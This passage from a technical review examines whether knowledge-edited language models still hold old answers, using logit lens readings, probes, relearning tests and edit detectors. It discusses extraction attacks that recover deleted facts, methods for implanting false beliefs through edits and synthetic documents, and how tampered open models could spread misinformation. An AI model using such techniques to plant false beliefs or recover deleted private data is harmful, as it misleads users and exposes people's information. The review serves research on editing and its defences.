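Tuning the layers is fair in a security test, but the success rates then apply to the most favourable layers, not typical ones. Tuning also weakens the evidence that the old answer gains probability and then loses it. The best version of Probability Delta for GPT-J used only the tokens that gained the most probability, so its success does not show a later loss.

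### Comparison with an unedited model

A rate of 38 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same attack succeeds before any edit. Patil and colleagues do not report that baseline, but two failed edits in their appendix approximate it. They tried to remove CounterFact answers from GPT-J by constrained fine-tuning, which trains one matrix further while limiting how much each weight can change. Two of the training objectives had almost no effect, with rewrite scores of 0.17 and 0.00 out of 100 and changes of at most 0.05 percentage points in accuracy on other facts.

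On these practically unedited models, Head Projection found the answer for 99 per cent of the facts and Probability Delta for 97 per cent. High rates are expected, since the sample contains only facts that the model answers correctly. Compared with this baseline, the ROME edit to "dummy" removed the old answer from the Head Projection list for about 62 per cent of the facts, so most of these edits changed what the lens shows in the upper layers. The old answer remained in the list for the other 38 per cent, which is the figure in the paper's abstract.

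### Why a list of twenty needs a guessing baseline

Both versions of the paper also omit how often an attack's list of 20 candidates would include the old answer by chance. For some questions, that rate could be high. CounterFact includes prompts about a person's native language and the continent where a place lies. A list of 20 common languages would include most people's native language, and a list of 20 has room for all seven continents.

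Suppose a guesser knows the relation but not the subject, and always lists the 20 most common answers to that kind of question. The success rate is

g = f₁ + f₂ + … + f₂₀

where fᵢ is the share of facts that have the i-th most common answer. The logit lens is at least as well placed as this guesser, because the prompt itself makes words of the right kind probable. Dublin and Switzerland appear in the Madrid example for no better reason. The example has a second weakness: the name "Autonomous University of Madrid" points to Spain all by itself, and no edit can take that clue out of the prompt.

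With a baseline at each end, one could rescale the attack's success rate a to

(a − g) / (u − g)

where u is the rate on the unedited model. The result is 0 if the lens does no better than guessing and 1 if the edit has made no difference. For Head Projection on the ROME edits to "dummy", a is 37 per cent and u is 99 per cent. If guessing never worked, the rescaled rate would be 37 per cent. If g were 20 per cent it would be 21 per cent, and if g were 37 per cent nothing would be left. Which of these is closest to the truth is unknown. A fair guesser should also get no more distinct words than the attack, whose list is often shorter than 20 because neighbouring layers tend to share their top tokens.

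The 18 per cent success rate with a single candidate is harder to attribute to luck, because one guess is often right by chance only when one answer is much more common than the others. In that respect, it is better evidence than the more widely quoted 38 per cent.

The baseline matters little to an attacker whose list contains the right phone number, since phone numbers are nearly impossible to guess. But it is essential for judging whether an edited model still holds the old fact. The most direct test would compare how often the lens lists "Seattle" after the Space Needle edit with how often it lists unconnected cities such as Denver or Boston.

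### When the edit inserts a false answer

Patil and colleagues tested the usual kind of edit as well as the less common one that replaces an answer with "dummy". In the usual kind, which they call Error Injection, ROME or MEMIT inserts a false but plausible answer from the dataset. They included it only for comparison, because teaching a model falsehoods is not a realistic way to protect private data, but these results are the paper's most relevant to the study of editing. The table gives the percentage of facts for which each attack found the old answer with a budget of 20.

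| Model and edit | Dataset | Rewrite score | Head Projection | Probability Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | CounterFact | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | CounterFact | 97.7 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| GPT-J, ROME | zsRE | 99.4 | 20.7 | 45.1 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | zsRE | 85.9 | 89.7 | 80.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | CounterFact | 98.0 | 99.72 | 99.99 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | CounterFact | 99.5 | 89.3 | 89.7 |
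| Llama-2, ROME | CounterFact | 75.1 | 64.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-J, failed edit | CounterFact | 0.0 | 99.3 | 96.9 |

On CounterFact, ROME made GPT-J give the new answer with near certainty, yet Head Projection found the old answer as often as in an unedited model. On zsRE, the old answer stayed on Head Projection's list for only a fifth of the facts after ROME edited GPT-J.

The paper and its appendix don't explain this gap. Neither the dataset nor ROME alone can be responsible, because MEMIT left the old answer visible for 90 per cent of the zsRE facts and ROME did so for 99.2 per cent of the CounterFact facts. If stronger edits hide the old answer better, edit strength might explain the difference between ROME and MEMIT on zsRE, but not the difference between ROME's results on the two datasets, because its rewrite scores were almost identical on both.

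The choice of layers may be part of the reason. The appendix lists one set of layers per model and does not specify which dataset the 100 tuning facts came from. If they came from CounterFact, the layers may suit zsRE less well. Probability Delta, which covers more layers, did find the old answer more than twice as often after the ROME edits on zsRE. But layers 17 to 21 can reveal old answers on zsRE, as they did for 89 per cent of the facts after MEMIT's edits to "dummy".

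The gap between "dummy" and a false answer on CounterFact, 37 against 99 per cent, is also large. It may have a geometric cause, which Patil and colleagues did not test. Suppose the edit changes the last token's hidden state by a vector d. Apart from the rescaling step, the lens score of a word w then changes by

Δs(w) = d · u_w

where u_w is the column of the output matrix for w. To raise "Paris", d must have a large product with the column for "Paris". Words of the same kind tend to have similar columns, so the same vector will probably raise Seattle, London and Denver as well. A vector that raises "dummy" gives cities no such help, and "Seattle" can more easily drop out of the top four. An ordinary edit could therefore keep the old answer visible partly by supporting it.

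This effect could not explain a 99 per cent success rate in picking out the right city from hundreds of others. If the figure is correct, some support specific to the old answer must have survived the edit, at least in relations with many possible answers.

The figures for false answers seem to need checking, though. The code's instructions, available in Ecosyste.ms' *Information Deletion Attacks and Defenses* (2023), set a sample of 700 facts for GPT-2 XL. The reported rate is 99.99 per cent, but the closest rates possible with 700 facts are 99.86 and 100 per cent. The extraction rates for all other kinds of edit in GPT-2 XL do correspond to whole numbers of facts out of 700. The false-answer row for fine-tuning in GPT-J also repeats four figures from the Llama-2 results. These may be harmless slips, or the runs may have used a different sample, but the paper's most striking result is worth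 replicating before anyone builds on it.

The figure for Llama-2 is more moderate, at about 65 per cent, but its edits were also less successful. Without the rate for an unedited Llama-2, one can't tell how much of the drop from 100 per cent the edits caused.

### How the new answer rises through the layers

Patil and colleagues pooled several layers into one list, so their rates do not show how an answer develops from layer to layer. Jeong, Sun and colleagues (2025) plotted this development for the new answer in *STEAM*. They used 1,000 CounterFact facts that the model knew and whose old and new answers were single tokens. For each edit, they also gathered genuine facts with the new answer from Wikidata, a public database, and discarded any that the model could not recall. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to London, the genuine facts might be that the River Thames flows through London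 and that Big Ben is there.

They then applied the logit lens at the last token of the edited prompt in the edited model, and of the genuine prompts in the unedited model. For the genuine facts, the average probability of "London" rose gradually across the layers. For the edited fact, it jumped from the middle layers onwards and soon levelled off. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the edit works as a shortcut to the new word and bypasses the model's normal process for recalling facts.

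The jump happens later than layer 5, where the edit was made. This fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall, in which attention moves the answer from the last subject token to the last token in later layers. The sharpness of the jump is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems, because both curves are averages. If each genuine fact also appeared abruptly, but at different layers, such as 12, 17 and 23, their average would still climb gradually. The edited facts all enter the model at the same layer and may reach the last token at similar depths, which would keep their average steep.

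The edited model's confidence in the new answer may contribute too. ROME searches directly for a vector that makes the new answer probable, whereas ordinary training rarely makes one continuation nearly certain. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef et al., 2026) reports that in GPT-2 XL, the original answers had a mean probability of 0.045 before editing, and the new answers had a mean probability of 0.87 after ROME. A curve that ends much higher will usually climb faster. Plotting each fact separately, and matching edited and genuine facts by their final probability, would remove both problems.

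Jeong and colleagues also made a measurement that does not depend on the output matrix. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states for the genuine London facts and computed the cosine similarity between this average and the hidden state for the Eiffel Tower prompt. Up to the edited layer, a ROME edit to GPT-J left the similarity unchanged, as it must. Above that layer, the hidden state gradually became less similar than before the edit to the states that normally precede the answer "London", even though the edited model gives that answer.

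They increased the similarity after the edit by adding a term to ROME's search that pulls the hidden states at layers 13 to 17 towards the average for genuine facts. Accuracy on questions that combine the edited fact with another one rose from 32.4 to 37.0 per cent in GPT-J, from 45.4 to 47.4 per cent in Qwen2 and from 42.8 to 45.9 per cent in Llama 3. The unusual path of the edited fact therefore seems to matter for reasoning, but correcting it this way solved only a small part of the problem.

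The lens curves in *STEAM* do not include the old answer, "Paris". They show where "London" becomes visible, but not whether "Paris" ranked above it before that point.

### Other lens studies, and some that find less

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) applies the logit lens to two-hop questions after editing the first fact in the chain. The new intermediate answer rose steadily with depth and reached a median rank of 34 at the final layer, compared with 1,072 before the edit. The hidden states before and after the edit also differed more in the middle and later layers than in the early ones. These results concern how well the new fact spreads, and they too leave out the old intermediate answer.

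Some logit lens readings show little sign of the old answer. At the last subject token, for example, Xie and colleagues found that it scored lower than the new answer throughout the earlier layers. The result therefore depends on which token is read. The search for v* acts directly on the last subject token, while the prompt's last token also receives contributions from other tokens and from later layers.

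The editing method probably matters as well. *SUIT* (2025) describes a method that builds its change to the hidden state from two parts, one along a direction for the new answer and one along a direction for the old. In an edit that makes Apple the developer of the Chrome browser, adding more of the first part raised the score of "Apple" and adding more of the second lowered the score of "Google", though the two effects were not perfectly separate. Unlike ROME, this method explicitly acts against the old answer, so the lens would probably show less of it after the edit. Patil and colleagues also tried training objectives that target the lens readings, with mixed success.

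To see whether an edit weakens the old answer or merely raises the new one, one has to follow both. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) sets out a procedure for this. For every attention block and MLP, it computes how much adding the block's output to the residual stream changes the log-probability of an answer y:

C(y) = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

Here h is the residual stream before the block and c is the block's output. Subtracting the unedited model's value from the edited model's value isolates the effect of the edit for both the new and the old answer.

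Even this measure can mislead, because probabilities sum to one. If a block does nothing except raise the score of "Paris", the log-probability of "Seattle" falls, although its own score is unchanged. Comparing Seattle with Denver removes the problem, since the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their scores:

log p(Seattle) − log p(Denver) = s(Seattle) − s(Denver)

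If this difference shrinks after the edit, Seattle has lost support of its own.

Logit lens readings can also be badly calibrated in early layers, according to *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems that restricts its own readings to the last ten layers. By that standard, layers 8 and 9 in the Probability Delta attack would be weak evidence. *MicroLens* (2026) compares the logit lens with another decoding method, the J-lens, on two-hop questions in unedited models. The J-lens detected the intermediate step at layer 7, and the logit lens only at layer 22. So when the logit lens doesn't show the old answer in the lower half of a model, the answer may still be present in a form that the output matrix cannot decode.

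### Where does the new answer overtake the old?

Together, these findings fit two explanations equally well. One is late override, in which the edited model first moves toward "Seattle" and switches to "Paris" shortly before the output.

Patil and colleagues and Jeong and colleagues both edited GPT-J with ROME, at neighbouring layers. Patil and colleagues found the old answer most easily at layers 17 to 21. Jeong and colleagues found that the new answer rose sharply from the middle layers and soon levelled off. Head Projection counts the old answer, "Seattle", as found if it is among the top four tokens, even if the new answer, "Paris", ranks first. Perhaps "Paris" leads at the last token from the first layer where either city is visible, and "Seattle" stays second through the upper layers. The new answer would then already lead by the middle of the model, rather than overtaking the old one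 in later layers.

The two accounts differ in the crossover layer, the lowest layer from which the new answer stays ahead of the old one up to the output. Measuring it takes only the lens scores for the old and new answers at each layer for each edited fact. Averages are not enough, since an average crossover at layer 18 could come from one group of facts that switch at layer 12 and another at layer 24. Neither study reports this layer for the ordinary edited prompt.

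"Late" describes one part of the process, since the edit changes a matrix at layer 5 or 6 but the new answer becomes visible at the last token only many layers later. Holmov and colleagues also trace the success of edits to later layers, where attention concentrates on the signal that the edit introduced. "Override" is harder to justify from lens readings, because it implies that the old answer would have won without competition from the new one. Testing that requires removing the new answer's support and checking what the model outputs instead.

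## What do trained probes find in edited models?

Linear probes can find an old answer that the logit lens misses, but a probe predicts only what its training labels describe. Researchers have used probes on edited models to predict which answer a hidden state encodes, whether the model represents a statement as true, and whether someone has edited the fact. Only the first type of probe tests directly for the old answer.

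### Athletes and their sports

Guo and colleagues looked for old answers in edited versions of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They used a set of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. In the main experiment, they chose 16 or 64 athletes and trained the model to give each of them one of the two wrong sports, picked at random. They didn't use ROME or a related method, but ordinary fine-tuning with the loss

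L = λ₁ L_injection + λ₂ L_retain + λ₃ L_SFT

The injection term falls as the new sport becomes more probable. The other two terms preserve the sports the model gives for the remaining athletes and its predictions on general text. As in ROME, no term acts directly on the old answer.

The edits differed in which weights the training could change. Output tracing selects the components with the largest effect on the model's final answer. Guo and colleagues did this with causal tracing and with attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching. Fact lookup selects the MLPs that add the sport to the athlete's hidden state. These were the MLPs in layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in the other two models, where the accuracy of probes on the unedited model rose steeply. Both kinds of edit could change the same number of parameters. For comparison, Guo and colleagues trained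 random components, all the MLPs, and the whole model.

The edits performed about equally well on the prompt used in training, "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". Guo and colleagues then trained probes on the hidden states after every layer, one probe for each sport, using athletes whose sport they had not edited. They applied the probes to the edited athletes and took the sport with the highest score. A common worry about probes is that they memorise their training data, but these probes could not have memorised the edited athletes' sports because those athletes were not in that data.

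After output-traced edits, the probes predicted the old sport for almost 100 per cent of the edited athletes at some early layers. They predicted it least often after fact-lookup edits, when the old sport's share of predictions fell fairly steadily towards zero through the layers as the new sport's share rose towards 100 per cent. The old sport's share also peaked much higher in the early layers after edits to random components, all MLPs or the whole model than after fact-lookup edits, at least on average over the three models.

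### Which layers could the edits have changed?

The figure of almost 100 per cent is less surprising given where the edits were. In Gemma-7B, both output-tracing methods favoured MLPs in later layers. An edit does not change the hidden states below the lowest component it modifies, so a probe finds the old sport there exactly as often as before. A high rate in these layers shows that the probe works on the unedited model, but shows nothing about the edit except its position.

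The results for the other two models are less clear. Attribution patching again favoured later MLPs, but causal tracing also picked out some of the early fact-lookup MLPs, especially in Gemma-2-9B. If old answers remain readable above those MLPs, the position of the edit does not explain why. However, the main curves average over models with 28, 42 and 32 layers, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge is not entirely valid. The curves therefore cannot neatly separate readings that had to survive the edit from those that might not have.

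The edits to all MLPs and to the whole model are a better test because they could change the early layers. In Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, they still left the old sport more readable in those layers than fact-lookup edits did, so much of their effect evidently occurred outside those layers. But in Gemma-2-9B, the edits to all MLPs, to random MLPs and to the whole model did about as well as fact-lookup edits.

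Restricting the training to early MLPs changes the readings, plausibly because the later layers keep their original weights in a fact-lookup edit. Those layers still rely on receiving the sport in the form that early MLPs normally supply. The easiest way to make them output "football" is probably to write "football" into the hidden state in that form. Probes trained on other athletes detect this form, so they should find the new sport. If training can also change the later layers, it can leave "basketball" in the hidden state and alter how those layers turn it into an answer.

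Guo and colleagues tried to measure this tendency by editing CounterFact facts with a learned mask that set about 6 million weights to zero. They compared the share of weights removed from the fact-lookup MLPs with the share removed from the heads and MLPs that extract the answer. When the mask could cover the whole model, it removed 1.3 per cent of the weights in the extraction heads, 0.12 per cent in the extraction MLPs and 0.10 per cent in the fact-lookup MLPs. Guo and colleagues conclude that unrestricted and output-traced edits mainly target extraction. The figure for the heads supports this, but the two groups of MLPs hardly differ. With causal tracing, the mask removed a slightly smaller share from the extraction heads (0.11 per cent) than from the fact-lookup MLPs (0.13 per cent).

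A low reading for the old sport doesn't prove that the model has lost the original answer. The method always picks the highest-scoring of three sports, so once "football" leads, the reading for "basketball" is zero even if it comes a close second. A fairer test would take athletes edited from basketball to football and compare the probes' scores for basketball and baseball. If basketball still scored higher than baseball, a trace of the old answer would remain. Guo and colleagues do not report this comparison.

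### Multiple choice and relearning

The probe results matter more because the edited models also differed in other behavior. Guo and colleagues asked the models for each athlete's sport as a multiple-choice question, with golf as a fourth option and some solved examples in the prompt. Only the fact-lookup edits carried over to this format to a meaningful extent. Models with these edits chose the new sport at a rate more than 40 percentage points higher than models with any other kind of edit.

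A related experiment aimed to make the models forget every basketball player's sport without inserting a new one. The table gives the percentage of players for whom the model still answered "basketball".

| Weights trained | Usual prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 |
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 |
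| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 |

The problem is clearest with attribution patching. On the usual prompt, the edited models never answered "basketball", but in multiple choice they did so for three quarters of the players. Training the whole model gave results much closer to those of fact lookup than to those of either form of output tracing. But a model can also score well on this task by avoiding the word "basketball", regardless of what it still encodes about each player. The experiment with individual athletes is more informative because the model must still answer "basketball" for other players.

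On CounterFact, each multiple-choice question offered the old answer, the new answer and two other wrong answers. For this dataset, Guo and colleagues located fact lookup by patching individual connections instead of using probes. They identified the components that directly affect the output, then chose the MLPs with the largest effect through those components. Fact-lookup edits again held up best in multiple choice. They also did best on paraphrases, except when the researchers inserted the facts in several batches, where edits to random components did better.

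The edits also differed in how easily the models relearned the old answers. After retraining on the true sports of half the edited athletes, models with causal-tracing edits recovered up to 63 per cent of the old answers for the other half, well above the roughly one-third expected from random guessing among three sports. Models with fact-lookup edits recovered about 20 per cent, which suggests that those edits mostly still held.

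Here too, the edits to all MLPs, to random components and to the whole model were competitive with fact lookup. The relearning result therefore reflects a weakness of output-traced edits more than a unique strength of fact lookup. It also depends on the task, since no edit to CounterFact facts allowed more than 7 per cent recovery, while every model recovered completely when the edit had changed every player of one sport to golf. The complete recovery is easy to explain, because a model retrained on half the basketball players can learn to answer "basketball" for the others.

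Guo and colleagues also tried to recover old answers without changing any weights. They added a few artificial input vectors to the end of the prompt, optimised them on half the edited facts and tested them on the rest. This mostly failed, except with Gemma-2-9B on the athletes, where accuracy on the old answers rose above 60 per cent after output-traced edits but stayed below 40 per cent after edits to the fact-lookup MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model.

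### Does location matter after all?

These results are relevant to the claim by Hase and colleagues that causal tracing does not predict which layer is best to edit. Guo and colleagues agree about causal tracing, since edits guided by output tracing often did no better than training the whole model, and sometimes did worse. But they argue that some ways of locating a fact are better than others, and that it helps to find the MLPs that supply the fact to later layers.

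The two studies mostly measure different things, so they conflict less than this suggests. Hase and colleagues measured how well an edit changes the answer to its own prompt and to paraphrases. Guo and colleagues also found little difference between locations on the trained prompt, but they did find differences in multiple-choice questions, relearning and the hidden states, which Hase and colleagues did not test. The choice of location can therefore make no difference to whether an edit succeeds but still affect what remains of the old answer.

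The results for output tracing can't be assumed to hold for ROME. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose ROME's layer, but in GPT-J that layer is 5 or 6, which is early in the network and in roughly the same range as fact lookup in the models that Guo and colleagues studied. ROME also makes a single rank-one change at the last subject token, whereas fine-tuning can alter many weights in many directions. No one has yet reported results from the athlete probes on a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit.

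### Does the model represent the new fact as true?

A truth probe classifies whole statements. Applied to the edited Space Needle model, it would show whether the hidden state for "The Space Needle is in Paris" resembles those for true or false statements, but it would not name a city.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used truth probes to compare three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B a false fact. The first was AlphaEdit. The second was a system prompt, the best of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The third was synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on 40,000 ordinary web pages mixed with 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat the false fact as true.

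Slocum and colleagues trained the probes on 200 true and false statements about the categories of real-world entities, such as whether a name belongs to a company or a plant. The probes read the hidden state of the final token after layer 35. The researchers turned multiple-choice questions about each implanted fact into pairs of statements, one with the original answer and one with the new answer. They counted a pair as a success only if the probe classified the new answer as true and the original as false.

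Prompting and synthetic documents both had a high success rate for most facts, but not for the most egregiously false ones, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A system prompt doesn't change the weights, so the original knowledge is still there, yet with prompting the probe classified the original fact as false. The same probe result after a weight edit is therefore not evidence that the edit replaced the old association.

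Slocum and colleagues also repeated the probing after telling the model that it had recently learned something false and should answer according to what it really believed. This lowered the probe's success rate more for prompted facts than for facts from synthetic documents, so the same hidden-state measure can give different results for a fact depending on the surrounding text.

AlphaEdit did poorly overall in the study, and Slocum and colleagues don't list it among the methods whose facts passed the standard probes. This doesn't establish that the edited model still represents the original fact as true, because a pair of answers also fails if the probe classifies both as true or both as false.

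It is also unclear whether the edits took hold. The implanted facts were stories of several paragraphs, which Slocum and colleagues had to split into one-sentence edits. They report that the subjects and objects were often long phrases, and that AlphaEdit tended to implant one aspect of a story without making the whole coherent. Using more rewordings of each sentence did not consistently help. The probe questions may also produce keys unlike those of the edited sentences, which would weaken what the edit adds to the hidden states. The result is good evidence that AlphaEdit is poorly suited to implanting stories, but weak evidence about what remains after a successful edit to a single fact, such as the location of the Space Needle.

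### Probes that look for implanted facts

A probe trained on implanted facts might find a difference that a standard truth probe, trained on ordinary statements, misses. To test this, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted to the probe's dataset. They trained a probe on the hidden states after layer 15, using statements about 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining fact, and repeated this for each fact. They included implanted true facts to stop the probe from classifying every recently trained fact as false.

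These probes recognised most of the implanted falsehoods. Whether a fact from synthetic documents escaped depended on how plausible it was:

| Type of false fact | Example | Result for synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | The regime of Bashar al-Assad in Syria survived an uprising in December 2024 | The probe missed all of these facts |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | The probe missed three of five |
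| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | The probe identified the falsehoods |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | The probe identified the falsehoods |

The model's training data contained no reports of what really happened in the later events, so these show how an implanted fact looks when there is no original knowledge to suppress. The three undetected earlier events are more relevant because the training data did contradict their implanted versions. The probe could not learn from the other facts a single direction that separated these implanted versions from genuine knowledge.

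In their summary, Slocum and colleagues treat a probe's high accuracy at detecting false facts as a sign that the model still "knows" the originals, but they also warn that the difference a probe detects may not be disbelief. They examined what one such probe had learned using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Some of the features most strongly aligned with the probe concerned falsehood, including conspiracy theories and wrong statements about geography. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to things being normal, cautious or traditional.

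The features for normality probably reflect how the documents were written. The synthetic documents contained words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text, presumably because the model that wrote them presented the false facts as unexpected. A probe can use traces of this wording to identify implanted facts even if nothing of the original fact remains. When Slocum and colleagues left the implanted true facts out of the probe's training data, the probe could use any sign of synthetic training. It then detected more of the earlier events but still missed all the later ones.

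A shift in a truth probe's readings also needs to be specific to the edited fact. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used truth probes to measure belief probabilities before and after training on synthetic documents. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the training also shifted control beliefs that should have stayed the same. Llama-3 8B kept its control beliefs more stable, but did not always extend the new belief strongly to related statements. Without these controls, a general drift in how a model represents truth could be mistaken for a change in one fact.

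### False facts in the prompt

In a later study, *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to accept any fact placed in a special tag in its system prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tag, and tested the model on facts it had not seen in training. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on the false fact without citing the prompt rose from 9 per cent in the original model to 86 per cent after training on 10,000 facts.

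Sutradhar and Roger checked the hidden states with the Jacobian lens, which resembles the logit lens but first passes the hidden state through a linear map that approximates how a change at that layer affects the final layer. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" appeared in the middle layers as the model processed an answer. In the original model, these words appeared far more strongly with a false fact in the prompt than with no fact. In the trained model, they appeared about as strongly with a false fact in the tag as with a true one. A model trained on synthetic documents about one false fact showed little sign of falsehood for that fact, but still showed signs of it for other false facts.

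Qwen3-8B seems to represent a prompted fact as false, whereas the truth probes on Llama 3.3 70B mostly classified prompted facts as true. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Slocum and colleagues used carefully chosen, persuasive prompts and probed the final token of an answer, while Sutradhar and Roger stated the fact in the tag and looked for particular words. Sutradhar and Roger also had to give the original model answers written by the trained model, because the original did not act on the false fact on its own. A model may represent text it would not have produced as wrong for other reasons, although they found similar results when they gave the model only the prompt.

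The study is another reason not to take a standard truth probe's reading of a prompted fact at face value. Sutradhar and Roger did not test AlphaEdit or any similar method, so the study does not change the conclusions about weight editing, but it does give another example of original knowledge that a probe largely misses. They chose their learning rate so that the trained model would accept a false fact only when the tag contained it. Without the tag, belief in the false facts stayed at the original model's level. The weights must therefore still support the original facts, even though the lens finds almost no sign of falsehood when the tag is present.

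Sutradhar and Roger also trained a version of the model with reinforcement learning to stop mentioning the tag as its source. They warn that the reward was close to their main measure of belief, so a higher score might show only that the model had learned not to mention the tag. The lens offers a partial check, but they fitted it on the original model, so it could miss the model's representation of falsehood if fine-tuning changes that representation.

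### Can a probe tell that someone has edited a fact?

Detecting edits is useful even to someone who doesn't care about the old answer, because anyone can download an open model, insert misinformation with a few edits and upload it again. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether an edited model's hidden states and output probabilities can be used to tell if a fact came from its original training or from an edit.

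Youssef and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN, using facts from zsRE and CounterFact. MEND and MALMEN train a separate network that converts the gradient for a new fact into a weight change. For each combination of model, method and dataset, they made 1,000 edits and kept those that also worked on a paraphrase of the prompt. For GPT-J on CounterFact, this left 837 edits with ROME, 622 with MEMIT, 758 with MEND and 297 with MALMEN.

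Researchers took the last token's hidden state after the final layer and projected it onto the single direction that best separates edited from unedited facts. In the unedited model, the two groups overlapped, as expected. They separated clearly after ROME edits, less clearly after MEMIT edits, and remained mixed after MEND or MALMEN edits. A nonlinear classifier trained on hidden states and output probabilities detected edits well overall, needed little training data and worked on related models. A user who doesn't know which facts someone has edited can therefore make edits to a similar model and train the classifier on those.

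Youssef and colleagues attribute the separation between edited and unedited facts after ROME and MEMIT edits to the models' high confidence in the edited facts. The unedited GPT-J rarely gave very high probabilities to its top predictions for the CounterFact prompts. ROME and MEND raised these probabilities the most for edited facts. MEND also raised them for unedited facts, which may explain why its edits were harder to separate despite the high confidence. The difference in confidence between the two groups would then distinguish them. This difference must be present in some form in the final hidden state, because the model computes its output probabilities from it.

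None of this depends on the old answer. If an edit erased every trace of "Seattle" and gave "Paris" a probability close to 1, the classifier could recognise the edit from that high probability alone. It might miss an edit that left "Seattle" fully intact in the middle layers but gave "Paris" only the modest probability typical of genuine facts. The old answer is even harder to isolate in the final layer, because the model has already selected the new one by that point.

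Looking for the old answer in the same models would require a probe that uses the old answers as labels. For CounterFact relations with only a few common answers, one could follow the athlete experiment by training the probe on unedited facts, applying it to facts edited with ROME or MEMIT, and counting only results from layers above the edit.

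## Is the old answer still used, or only readable?

Even if a probe or lens finds "Seattle" in the hidden states of the edited Space Needle model, above the edited layer and more clearly than any unconnected city, the later layers might not use it. Testing this requires changing the hidden states and observing the effect on the output. Xie and colleagues did this in the main causal study of edited models.

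### What probes find and models ignore

A probe can score well simply because it has memorised its training labels. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained a second probe on random labels. For parts of speech, each distinct word gets a random tag, so that every occurrence of "carrot" might count as a verb. The difference between the two probes is the selectivity:

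selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Two layers of ELMo, an early language model, gave almost the same accuracy on parts of speech but very different selectivity. The probe's capacity also matters. Hewitt and Liang redesigned probes with a hidden layer to make them more selective, with a fairly small loss of accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still defines selectivity this way. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for the structure of bracket sequences reached 100 per cent accuracy on real labels, while control probes stayed at the baseline of about 24 per cent.

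*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind the control, that only the probe can supply the random tags. A hidden state that identifies a word already contains enough information to look up any tag attached to that word. The paper tested a method that predicted the random tags with 74 per cent accuracy, only 20 points below its accuracy on the real ones, although other tests suggested that the method was selective.

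For edited facts, a control task would assign each landmark a random city. No probe could then predict the cities of landmarks missing from its training data, so probes tested on new subjects, like those of Guo and colleagues, pass this control almost automatically. Passing it doesn't show that later layers use the information the probe reads.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) found that models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another also encoded linguistic properties the task did not require. In artificial tasks, the models encoded such properties well above chance even when the properties were random noise in the training data.

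*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) gives a cleaner demonstration. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could decode the depth of nesting, with a correlation of 0.67 on harder versions of the task. Removing the decoded directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to the bracket it had to match reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

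However, Sharma and colleagues also intervened on the vectors that determine where the attention head attends, and found that the depth and distance information did play a part there. So one failed intervention doesn't prove that a model doesn't use the information a probe decodes.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) expresses the gap between available and used information as a ratio:

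η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

V is the true value, H is the hidden state, Y is the model's choice among a set of candidates, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable tells us about another. The ratio lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that the output reflects little of what the hidden state contains. The ratio is too coarse for edited facts because it depends only on which candidate the model chooses. If a trace of "Seattle" lowers the probability of "Paris" from 99 to 95 per cent, the model still chooses "Paris", so the trace counts as unused.

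### Biased and missing readings

The logit lens can't memorise labels, but Belrose and colleagues found that it systematically gives some words more probability than the final layer does, and that this bias lasts almost to the end of the network. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the logit lens's top predictions in early layers mostly fall outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens. The remaining tokens number in the tens of thousands, so even arbitrary predictions would mostly come from them. The tuned lens mostly shows frequent words in these layers, and the paper's checks indicated that this was not a by-product of how the lens was trained.

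The tuned lens is harder to interpret on edited models. It is trained to match the model's final output at every layer, so a lens trained on the unedited model might decode an early state for "Needle" as "Seattle" because such states used to lead to that answer. This would predict what the original layers would have done with the state, but the edited layers may do something else.

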